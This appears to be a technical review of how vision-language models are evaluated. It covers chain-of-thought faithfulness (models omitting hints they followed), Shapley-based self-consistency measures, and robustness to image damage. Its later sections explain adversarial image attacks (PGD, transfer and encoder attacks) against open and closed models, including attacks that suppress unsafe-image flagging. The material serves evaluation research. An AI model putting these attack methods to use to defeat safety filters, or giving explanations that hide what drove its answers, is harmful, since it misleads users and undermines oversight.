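In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the common practice of treating an unmentioned hint as evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because a short explanation can't list every influence on an answer. Reasoning that omits a hint may still accurately describe part of how the model reached its answer. They tested this on text-only models, using hints attributed to a professor, hidden in metadata or conveyed by black squares next to options. When the three smaller models switched to the hinted answer, they left the hint out of their reasoning at least 80% of the time.

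Zaman and Srivastava sampled many responses and calculated the chance that at least one of k hint-following responses would name the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% at k = 16. For the other two small models it stayed below 50%, and for the other hints it barely rose. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

This evidence depends on a weak judge. Only 36% of the responses it labelled as naming the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the responses that named it. Repeated sampling also makes a false alarm more likely: a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of responses at random would flag at least one of 16 responses about 56% of the time. The nearly flat results for the other hints suggest that false alarms are not the whole explanation, unless they were concentrated on the professor hint. Even if the mentions are real,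 a user who reads only one explanation does not benefit when a different sample mentions the hint.

Their stronger argument is that a hint can work through reasoning that never mentions it. They took the reasoning that a model wrote with the hint, put it after the question without the hint, and measured the change in probability:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint, ordinary reasoning)

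For the professor hint, this was above zero for all three smaller models on every dataset, so their reasoning affected the answer rather than merely justifying it afterwards.

But the reasoning might have this effect only because it states the hinted answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B show how strongly a stated answer can affect the result. On 50 photographs with misleading hints, the model got 3 answers right when it continued from its original reasoning, and 30 when that was replaced with reasoning written without hints. It got 38 right when given only the answer it had produced without hints, but just 1 when given the unhinted reasoning with the answer removed. A clearer test of Zaman and Srivastava's claim would remove the hinted answer from the reasoning before measuring the indirect effect.

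Their conceptual point still holds and applies to VLMs. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B called a purple polygon red without mentioning the hint, the hint may have changed how the model processed the colour. If the answer then came from that misreading, the explanation misdescribed the image and omitted the hint, but it correctly reported an intermediate cause. If the model took the answer directly from the hint and then described the polygon as red to match, the explanation was unfaithful. Both would count as silent failures. An evaluator could help distinguish them by keeping the hint and asking about the colour of a second, identical polygon. A model that merely copies the hinted option should still describe the second polygon correctly.

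## Comparing which inputs drive the answer and the explanation

An evaluator who plants a hint can detect only that hint's influence. Parcalabescu and Frank instead estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compare the two. If a model answers "yes" mainly because of the word "skier" but relies on the photograph to justify the answer, the contributions should differ, even if the explanation is accurate and supports the answer.

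### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are pieces of the input, and the winnings are the probability that the model gives to an output token. A piece's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the pieces could be added. This average captures contributions that removing one piece at a time would miss. If the question and the photograph are each enough to produce "yes", removing either one alone changes nothing, but each raises the probability of "yes" when it is added first.

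Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.50 with neither the question nor the photograph, 0.80 with the question alone, 0.60 with the photograph alone and 0.95 with both. The question adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.325. The photograph adds 0.10 or 0.15, so its value is 0.125. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.45. For N pieces, the formula is:

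φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of pieces that doesn't include j, and v(S) is the probability when the model receives only the pieces in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before j. A negative value means that the piece makes the output less likely. (The formula in Parcalabescu and Frank's paper lacks a factor of 1/N, but this makes no difference to their measures.)

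The values cannot be calculated exactly for a real input. Parcalabescu and Frank usually divide the image into 36 patches to match the number of text tokens. The resulting 72 or so pieces can form 2⁷² sets, or roughly 5 × 10²¹. They therefore estimate the values by running the model on a random sample of 2N + 1 sets, where N is the number of pieces, or about 145 sets in this case.

### From contributions to two measures

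An explanation has many tokens, and each input piece has a separate Shapley value for each of them. Some output tokens are much more probable than others, so the raw values are not comparable. Parcalabescu and Frank first divide each value by the total size of all the values for that output token t:

rⱼᵗ = φⱼᵗ / Σᵢ |φᵢᵗ|

They then average over the T tokens of the output:

cⱼ = (rⱼ¹ + rⱼ² + … + rⱼᵀ) / T

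MM-SHAP, the first of their measures, is the share of the total contribution that comes from text or from the image:

text share = Σ |cⱼ| over text pieces / Σ |cⱼ| over all pieces

image share = 1 − text share

CC-SHAP compares the contributions to the answer, aⱼ, with the contributions to the explanation, eⱼ. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced it for text-only models. The paper defines it as 1 minus the cosine distance, which is the same as the cosine similarity:

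CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ / (√Σ aⱼ² × √Σ eⱼ²)

It equals 1 when the two sets of contributions have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites.

In an invented example, the input consists of two words and two image patches.

| Input | Contribution to the answer | Contribution to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "skier" | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "goggles" | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Patch with the eyes | 0.1 | 0.3 |
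| Patch with the helmet | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The text share is 80% for the answer and 50% for the explanation. CC-SHAP is 0.26 / (0.60 × 0.51), or about 0.85. CC-SHAP is high even though the model relied far more on the image for its explanation than for its answer, so an evaluator needs both text share and CC-SHAP.

CC-SHAP also takes into account the signs of the contributions, which MM-SHAP ignores. If the patches had made the explanation less likely, with contributions of −0.3 and −0.2, the text share would still be 50%, but CC-SHAP would fall to 0.52. CC-SHAP can be negative only if some inputs push the answer and the explanation in opposite directions, so a shift of emphasis from text to image alone can bring it close to zero but not below.

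Averaging over tokens has its own drawbacks. A patch that makes "strap" more likely and the next word less likely may have an average contribution near zero. Averaging also counts "the" as much as "strap". Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that they have not shown averaging to be better than the alternatives.

### Results for four models

Parcalabescu and Frank tested four VLMs with about seven billion parameters each: BakLLaVA, two versions of LLaVA-NeXT (built on the language models Mistral and Vicuna) and mPLUG-Owl3. Most results come from 100 random samples per dataset. In some datasets, such as VQA, the model gives free-form answers to questions about photographs. In others, such as VALSE, it chooses between a correct caption and one that doesn't fit the image. The wrong captions in VALSE differ from the correct ones by a small phrase, such as a number or an action.

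| Task and model | Text share: answer | Text share: post-hoc explanation | Text share: chain of thought | CC-SHAP: post-hoc | CC-SHAP: chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA, BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| VQA, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| VQA, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| VQA, mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.34 |
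| VALSE, BakLLaVA | 88% | 71% | 64% | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| VALSE, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 96% | 85% | 75% | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| VALSE, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 91% | 87% | 84% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| VALSE, mPLUG-Owl3 | 87% | 85% | 84% | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Text contributed at least 85% to the answers on VQA. The image mattered more for explanations than for answers in every row, though only slightly for mPLUG-Owl3. The paper reports that the image mattered most in chains of thought. This is clear on VALSE, but on VQA the two kinds of explanation differ by at most two points, and for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral the image mattered less in chains of thought.

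A model with a text share of 97% may still rely on the image. The text includes instructions as well as the question. The multiple-choice prompts end with "The correct answer is: (", and without those words the model would have little reason to output a letter. Such words probably add a lot to the text share even though they don't help the model choose between the options. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral had a text share of 96% on 100 samples from MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs, but it chose the right caption for all of them, which it could hardly have done without using the image.

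The text share is also a poor measure of how much a model relies on typical answers. GQA balanced is a version of the GQA dataset with weaker language biases, so models should gain less from guessing. According to the paper's discussion, the text share rises on GQA balanced, but in the results table it falls by at most four points.

Parcalabescu and Frank partly attribute the negative CC-SHAP scores to the models' greater use of the image in explanations. The table gives little support for this. BakLLaVA's text share on VQA fell by 24 points between the answer and the post-hoc explanation, yet its CC-SHAP score was 0.22. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna's text share on VALSE fell by only four points, and its score was −0.05. A shift in emphasis from text to image can't make the score negative on its own, so some inputs must have had opposite effects on the answer and the explanation. But the negative averages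 are all close to zero, so the contributions were mostly unrelated rather than opposed.

The type of answer may explain more of the difference between VALSE and VQA. On VALSE, models answer with a letter, which depends on how the prompt labels the captions, but explain the answer in ordinary prose. On VQA, both the answer and the explanation are in words. All four models have higher or similar CC-SHAP scores on VQA compared with VALSE.

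The paper also concludes that most of these VLMs are less self-consistent than text-only models, but this holds mainly for the multiple-choice tasks. In Parcalabescu and Frank's text-only study, post-hoc scores for 11 models on three tasks ranged from −0.19 to 0.25. On VQA, BakLLaVA scores near the top of that range and mPLUG-Owl3 scores well above it. The tasks differ too much to firmly rank either type of model above the other.

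### Why edit-based tests gave 0% or 100%

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran six older tests on the three LLaVA-based models. One inserts a phrase into the question and another adds a suggested answer. The other four alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, replacing it with filler, adding a mistake or rewording it.

On VQA, the models passed the truncation, filler and mistake tests 100% of the time and the rewording test 0% of the time. All four tests check whether the answer changes when the reasoning is edited. A change counts as a pass on the first three, because the answer seems to depend on the reasoning, but as a failure on the rewording test, because the reasoning still means the same thing. Free-form answers are seldom worded exactly the same way twice, so almost any edit registers as a change, which explains the extreme scores.

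Judging whether the meaning has changed is harder. BakLLaVA's first answer placed a horse "on the sidewalk". Adding the irrelevant phrase "trial and error" to the question changed the answer to "city intersection", which was more accurate. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that even a person can't tell whether the two answers refer to the same place.

GPT-2 produced the reverse pattern in their text-only study. On a task with fixed labels, it almost never changed its answer, so it scored 0% on the truncation, filler and mistake tests and 100% on rewording. LLaMA-2-7B, a stronger model, scored from 1% to 65% on the same task, depending on the test.

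Multiple-choice answers avoid the problem of wording, and the paper treats the scores on those tasks as meaningful. These scores look less convincing when converted into the share of answers that changed, as in this table for MSCOCO.

| Change to the chain of thought | BakLLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 22% | 36% | 40% |
| Replaced with filler | 22% | 36% | 35% |
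| Mistake added | 23% | 36% | 38% |
| Reworded | 23% | 36% | 37% |

Rewording the reasoning changed the answer about as often as removing it or adding a mistake, and the averages on VALSE show the same pattern. The tests therefore seem to measure how easily any disturbance changes the answer, rather than whether the answer depends on the content of the reasoning. A useful control would be to ask for the answer again with the reasoning unaltered.

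CC-SHAP avoids these problems because it doesn't require judging whether two answers mean the same thing. It also gives a continuous score instead of a pass/fail result.

### What a CC-SHAP score can and cannot show

Similar contributions don't prove that the same reasoning produced the answer and the explanation. One explanation may place the skier's goggles over the eyes and another on the helmet, yet both could depend on the same words and image patches to the same degree. CC-SHAP measures how much each input matters, but not how the model uses it. Parcalabescu and Frank describe similar contributions as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

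Even "necessary" may be too strong. A model can answer "yes" after detecting a lens, but to write "a tinted lens covers the eyes" it also needs the lens's colour. The explanation then depends more on the image than the answer did, but it may still correctly report what led to the answer. This could also answer Parcalabescu and Frank's question of why models rely on the image to explain answers that depended little on it. A low score is a reason to examine an explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful.

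Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested CC-SHAP on text-only models set up so that the right explanation was known. They gave two copies of a model different false beliefs, for example that Berlin or London is the capital of France. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that cites London is therefore unfaithful for the copy given the Berlin belief. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time.

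For post-hoc explanations, CC-SHAP scored the faithful one higher in 47% to 56% of cases on fact-checking, counting and multi-step questions. On a fourth task, analogies, it did so in 35% of cases for one model and 90% for the other, but the models had not reliably adopted the false beliefs. CC-SHAP still did better than the other two post-hoc measures, though the comparison favors it because the other two give coarse scores that often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. The test has not been repeated on VLMs, but these results give little reason to trust CC-SHAP's score for a single explanation.

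The score also depends on the similarity measure. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, compared the inputs' contributions to answers and to explanations for two text-only Llama models, using more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. They recommend comparing the rank order of the inputs instead of using cosine similarity. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of commonsense questions, the average cosine similarity was 0.08 for the worst of five explanations and 0.09 for the best, while the rank correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.32.

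A wider spread of scores makes explanations easier to rank, but the ranking may still be wrong. The choice of measure clearly matters. In the invented example with a cosine similarity of 0.85, the rank correlation is only about 0.24 when ties are treated in the standard way.

Admoni and colleagues also calculated contributions by two faster methods that CC-SHAP does not use. One hides random parts of the input and fits a simple model to the results, and the other uses gradients. The two methods chose the same best explanation out of five only about 20% of the time, as often as two random rankings would, though the paper calls their agreement moderate. An explanation that looks consistent under one method may therefore look inconsistent under another. Consistency was also almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct, so CC-SHAP should not serve as a measure of accuracy.

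Two features of the VLM experiment may affect its scores. The first is the coarse division of the image. BakLLaVA uses the LLaVA-1.5 design, so each of the 36 patches covers 16 visual tokens. A goggle strap and the edge of the helmet would often fall in the same patch, and CC-SHAP could not separate their contributions.

The second is sampling error. Estimates of 72 values from 145 runs may be noisy, and unrelated errors in the two sets of contributions would pull their similarity towards zero. Parcalabescu and Frank found that average scores varied little over three runs, but a stable average can still be too low. An evaluator could check this by estimating the contributions to the same answer twice. If the similarity between the two estimates is well below 1, an explanation can't be expected to reach 1 either.

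More samples would reduce the noise but lengthen already long run times. CC-SHAP took about 7 minutes per example on a data-centre GPU. The LLaVA-NeXT models, which process each image at five resolutions, took about 25 minutes per example, or nearly 42 hours for 100 examples. The method also needs the probabilities of output tokens, which companies often don't provide for their closed models.

### Have newer models been measured?

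No CC-SHAP results appear to have been published for any VLM newer than mPLUG-Owl3 (August 2024). Researchers still use the measure on text-only models, as in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), which studies models compressed to use less memory. The age of the VLMs matters because three of the four handled chains of thought badly. BakLLaVA's accuracy on VQA fell from 72% to 31% when it reasoned first, while mPLUG-Owl3's fell only from 86% to 84%. The results for the three weaker models may be a poor guide to current VLMs, which developers train to reason before answering.

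Newer models do have Shapley results for their answers. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, tested nine VLMs, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL. They object that MM-SHAP ignores the direction of each contribution, so an image that corrects a wrong guess counts the same as one that reinforces it. Their method measures whether each input pulls the model towards the answer it would give from the text alone:

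v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_none) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The three distributions are over the model's answers when it is given only the text, none of the pieces, and the pieces in S. The method keeps the answer instruction in every input, so the instruction can't inflate the text's contribution as it can in MM-SHAP. The final score, LPB, is high when the text moves the model towards its text-only answer and the image doesn't move it away.

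On a benchmark of images that contradict common sense, accuracy fell from 96% in the tenth of responses with the lowest LPB to 15% in the tenth with the highest. Much of this drop follows from the benchmark's design, which makes the common-sense answer wrong. On two more ordinary datasets, LPB predicted Qwen3-VL-8B's errors much less well, with AUROCs of about 0.63 and 0.64.

Speed may be the more useful advance for testing explanations. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a small network to predict the Shapley values from the VLM's internal state, which cut the time per item from 23 seconds to 0.13 seconds. The resulting LPB scores correlated at about 0.99 with those from the slow method. So far they have reported results only for yes-or-no answers, but they say the method extends to open-ended text, which would make it possible to compare answers with explanations on current models in a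 reasonable time.

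## Measuring how image changes alter answers

Shapley values show which parts of an image an answer depends on, but not whether the answer would stay the same if the pixels changed. An evaluator can test this by applying ordinary damage, such as blur, or by searching for the most harmful change within a set limit.

### Ordinary damage

Saxena and colleagues put nine VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families through all 133 of their damage settings. They used 869 questions from MMBench, a general perception benchmark, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of specialist questions with ten options each. Averaging the drop in accuracy over 133 settings would hide a few large failures, so the benchmark also has two measures of the extremes:

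worst-case drop = largest drop in any setting

severe-failure rate = settings with a drop of more than 10% of clean accuracy / all settings

InternVL3.5-4B answered 86.3% of the MMBench questions correctly on clean images, so a drop of more than 8.6 percentage points counts as a severe failure. Its accuracy fell that far in 13 of the 133 settings (9.8%), and by 30.5 points in the worst one. Across the nine models, severe-failure rates on MMBench ranged from 3.8% to 9.8%, and worst-case drops from 26 to 34 points. A model can therefore avoid severe failure in more than 90% of the settings and still lose about a third of its accuracy in one of the others. The largest drops came from resampling, which changes an image's resolution, and elastic distortion, which bends it locally.

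Faint glass blur, which did more harm than heavy darkening, was also worse than heavy JPEG compression. It reduced accuracy more at its lowest strength than at its highest, on both benchmarks. That is the clearest evidence that visible severity is a poor guide to harm, because it involves only one kind of damage. Strength still matters on average, though. Saxena and colleagues divide each drop by the benefit of having an image at all:

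relative error = drop / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

On MMBench, the average across models and settings rose from 1.6% at low strength to 9.7% at high strength. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that blur and resampling disturb the fine structure within the patches that a vision encoder reads, while darkening leaves it intact.

Some on-off changes also caused large drops, shown here in percentage points and averaged over the nine models.

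| Change | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Turned upside down | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Mirrored | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Converted to greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Contrast adjusted automatically | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The first and third rows probably overstate the models' fragility, because flipping a picture changes the right answer to some questions but the benchmark keeps the original answer key. Inverting the colours causes the same problem for questions about colour.

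Having the image raised accuracy by only 11.9 points on average on MMMU-Pro, compared with 46.7 on MMBench, so there was less accuracy to lose when images were damaged. The smaller drops on MMMU-Pro therefore don't show that the models process images better there.

Severe-failure rates are also hard to compare between the two benchmarks. Gemma-3-12B's rate was 8.3% on MMBench and 27.1% on MMMU-Pro, although its worst-case drop was larger on MMBench (32.1 points against 9.9). Its clean accuracy on MMMU-Pro was only 33%, so a drop of 3.3 points was enough to count as severe. With 532 questions, some drops of that size are due to chance. If a harmless change switched an average of 5% of answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the measured drop would typically vary by about 1.4 points, and the largest of 133 such drops would probably exceed 3 points.

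### The attacker's objective

An attacker tailors the change to a particular image and model. The aim is to maximise the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the right answer less probability:

maximise L(x + δ, q, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the image, δ the change, q the question and y the right answer. A common loss is −log p(y | x + δ, q). If a model gives the right answer, "yes", a probability of 0.95 when asked about the skier's goggles, the loss is 0.05. If an altered image reduces the probability to 0.10, the loss rises to 2.3.

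Trying every permitted image is impossible, so attackers usually search by projected gradient ascent. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker moves all the values a small step in the harmful direction, returns any that have gone too far to the edge of the permitted range, and repeats:

next image = clip(current image + α × sign of the gradient)

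The step size is α, and "clip" limits how far each value can move from its original. With a budget of 8/255, a red value that started at 120 and has reached 131 goes back to 128. Most papers call the method projected gradient descent (PGD), because maximising a loss is the same as minimising its negative.

The search may miss the most harmful image, so an attack can fail even when a harmful change exists within the budget. Robust accuracy measured with any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure.

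### Choices that affect the result

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes a threat model by what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change.

A white-box attacker has the target model's weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's responses. In a transfer attack, the black-box attacker computes the altered image on other models, called surrogates, and relies on the target model making a similar mistake. The attacker can also send the target model many slightly different images and estimate the gradient from how its responses change.

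An untargeted attack succeeds if the response is wrong in any way. A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces a particular wrong response, such as a description of a different photograph chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, and their success rate is a poor measure of how often the model still answered correctly.

The evaluator has to decide how much the attacker may change the image (the budget ε), whether the attacker may also change the text, and how many steps the search may take. A search that stops early may miss changes that a longer one would find.

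The score should depend on the task. Robust accuracy is the natural choice for questions with a known answer. Captions have no single right wording, so evaluators usually measure how closely the caption matches a reference or a target, and may set a threshold for success.

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions, 800 of them correctly on clean images, and an attack makes 600 of those 800 answers wrong. Then:

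robust accuracy = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

attack success rate = 600 / 800 = 75%

The denominators differ because the model already gets 200 questions wrong, which leaves an untargeted attacker no correct answer to change on those questions. Counting them as successes too would make the rate 800/1,000, or 80%, for the same responses.

A second model might have the same robust accuracy of 20% but answer only 500 questions correctly on clean images and lose 300 of them under attack. It would look more robust on the other two measures, because its attack success rate would be 60% and its accuracy would fall by 30 points instead of 60. Reporting clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate together avoids this confusion.

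An attack occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. The evaluator should still count that item as wrong, because the attacker could have submitted the original image.

### Early attacks

Zhao, Pang and colleagues attacked six early VLMs with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of PGD. They treated the models as black boxes and tried to make each one give a target description unrelated to the image. They scored the attacks by the similarity between the response and the target description, measured with CLIP's text encoders.

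| Model | Clean image | Transfer attack | Transfer attack, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Responses to clean images already scored about 0.4 to 0.46 against unrelated text, so a score of 0.54 doesn't mean the attack was more than half successful. The transfer attack alone barely changed the scores for LLaVA and Img2Prompt, but adding queries raised both considerably. An evaluator who ran only the transfer attack could have concluded that these models were robust when the attack was just weak.

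In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, published the same year, Schlarmann and Hein studied targeted and untargeted attacks on models such as OpenFlamingo. They computed gradients through the whole model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) point out in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* that this takes a lot of computation.

### Undefended open models

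Zini and colleagues attack only the vision encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. Their untargeted attack pushes the encoder's output away from its output for the original image, and their targeted attack pulls it towards the output for another image. Neither attack requires a question or a correct answer. Because developers reuse encoders, an attacker may have white-box access to the encoder of a system whose other parts are secret.

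The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 50 steps. Each VLM described the altered image in one sentence, and a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether that sentence matched the VLM's description of the original or target image. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.10 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
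| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

These budgets are about 13, 26 and 51 steps on the 255-step scale, so even the smallest is larger than 8/255. The untargeted rates are high enough to show that all four models are fragile, though the exact figures depend on the judge. Two one-sentence descriptions of the same busy photograph can differ without either being wrong. Adding random noise of the same size would show how often the judge reports a difference when the change wasn't chosen to cause one.

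In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran untargeted PGD on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, using questions from VQA v2. Llama was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger perturbation budgets. A model that loses less accuracy can still give fewer correct answers under attack if its accuracy was lower to begin with.

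### Closed models

Outsiders can't compute gradients on closed models, so most evidence about these models' adversarial robustness comes from transfer attacks. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent results. Its attack, O-Attack, uses three public CLIP models to compute each altered image, without querying the model under attack. In one example, GPT-5.4 was given an altered photograph of an ostrich and described people riding an elephant through a shallow river.

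To score an attack, Nie and colleagues have the victim model caption both the altered image and the target image. A language model then rates the captions' similarity from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as success. They also ask VQA v2 questions about altered images, which gives something close to robust accuracy, with partial credit for some answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Success at 8/255 | Success at 12/255 | Success at 16/255 | VQA accuracy, clean → attacked |
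|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 64 | 77 | 70 → 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 63 | 82 | 45 → 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53 | 67 | 81 | 68 → 22 |
| Grok | 57 | 72 | 86 | 45 → 14 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59 | 71 | 83 | 79 → 21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 67 | 80 | 58 → 10 |

The Grok model is labeled 4.3 in some parts of the paper's results and 4.1 in others, and the paper's list of model identifiers gives Grok 4.1 Fast. The "frontier commercial" group includes some models with public weights, such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, but the attack did not use those weights.

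The VQA column is the most useful to someone who relies on the models' answers. At a perturbation size of 16/255, average accuracy across the six models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. The targeted attacks were designed to change the subject of a caption, so an attack aimed at the particular question might reduce accuracy further.

At 16/255, attack success rates on four other models in the commercial group ranged from 62% for MiMo V2.5 to 85% for GLM-4.6V. Among 14 further models, mostly open ones, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite had the lowest rate, at 49%. The rate was 71% for Gemma-3-12B, 88% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 96% for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

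Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested their attack, VISTA, on three closed models. VISTA queries a VLM about partly covered copies of an image to find the regions that most affect its responses, then concentrates the changes there. One version sends 121 queries per image to the attacked model itself, while the other queries only an open model. Both compute the pixel changes on public surrogate models. A similarity score of at least 0.3 counts as success, a looser standard than in the O-Attack study. The rates in the table are percentages of 100 image pairs.

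| Model | 4/255, with queries | 8/255, with queries | 16/255, with queries | 16/255, without queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26 | 82 | 97 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 | 46 | 85 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 5 | 70 | 64 |

The 95% confidence interval for Claude's 70% is 60% to 78%. The difference between the two versions of the attack is small compared with this uncertainty, but the effect of doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 is not.

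The newest models in the two studies are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their developers have since released newer ones. Nie and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to test whether more reasoning protects a model. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. They suggest that reasoning can amplify the attack, but a six-point difference could easily be chance unless the sample was large. It is safer to conclude only that reasoning offered no clear protection. When the models were asked to flag unsafe images, the attack reduced the average detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

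### Weak attacks

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 16/255 and ran some of the same older attacks for comparison. The success rates, in per cent, show how much the choice of attack matters.

| Attack | Nie and colleagues (score above 0.5) | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (score of at least 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 1 | 8 |
| M-Attack | 43 | 9 |
| FOA-Attack | 50 | 20 |
| The study's own attack, without queries | 82 | 64 |

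An evaluator who ran only AnyAttack would have concluded that Claude was almost immune. Testing only with an older method could lead to the same mistake. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, versions of the 2023 attack by Zhao, Pang and colleagues succeeded on at most 4% of images for each of the three closed models.

The two columns also show different success rates for M-Attack. The rate was almost five times as high in the study with the stricter threshold, so the threshold can't explain the difference. The surrogates, images or other settings may be responsible. Until someone reconciles the results, figures from the two studies shouldn't be compared, even when the model and budget match.

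Some results show that an attack is weak even without a comparison. Every change allowed at ε = 0.05 is also allowed at 0.20, so the best possible attack cannot do worse with the larger budget. Yet Zini and colleagues' targeted success on Phi-3.5-Vision stayed at about 2% when the budget quadrupled. The untargeted attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on the same model, which they call highly robust. The altered images did disrupt the model, so the search may have failed to steer it to the target.

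Their results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B raise a similar doubt. The white-box targeted attack succeeded on 9% of images at ε = 0.05 and 21% at 0.10. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's transfer attack reached 53% on the same model at 16/255, or about 0.06, without using its gradients. The images and judges differed, but an attacker who can use the gradients should be able to do at least as well as one who can't.

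Running an attack for more steps can also raise its success rate. Without querying the victim model, VISTA's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 52% after 100 steps to 61% after 200 and 64% after 300. An evaluator should keep adding steps until the success rate stops changing.

Running several attacks gives a stricter test if the evaluator counts an answer as robust only when it stays correct under all of them. In the invented example, suppose a second attack makes 500 of the 800 correct answers wrong, including 450 of the 600 that the first attack changed. Together the attacks change 650 answers, so robust accuracy is 15%, compared with 20% under the first attack alone and 30% under the second alone.

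### Lenient judges and strict thresholds

A judge that accepts vague or partly wrong responses as correct makes a model look more robust than it is. In a targeted test, a judge that requires a very close match to the target has the same effect, because it counts the attack as failed even when the response is badly wrong.

In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, they altered a picture of a motorboat so that, to a model, it would resemble sheep in a grassy field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. A lenient judge of correctness might give credit for the boat, and a strict judge of the target might object that the sheep are not in a field. Either verdict would count in the model's favour, even though the answer would leave a user believing that there were sheep in the picture.

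Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report how the threshold changes the success rate for the version of their attack that queries the victim.

| Model | At least 0.3 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 | At least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

The responses are the same in every column, but the threshold affects even the ranking of the models. GPT-5 looks more vulnerable than Gemini at 0.3 and about equally vulnerable at 0.8.

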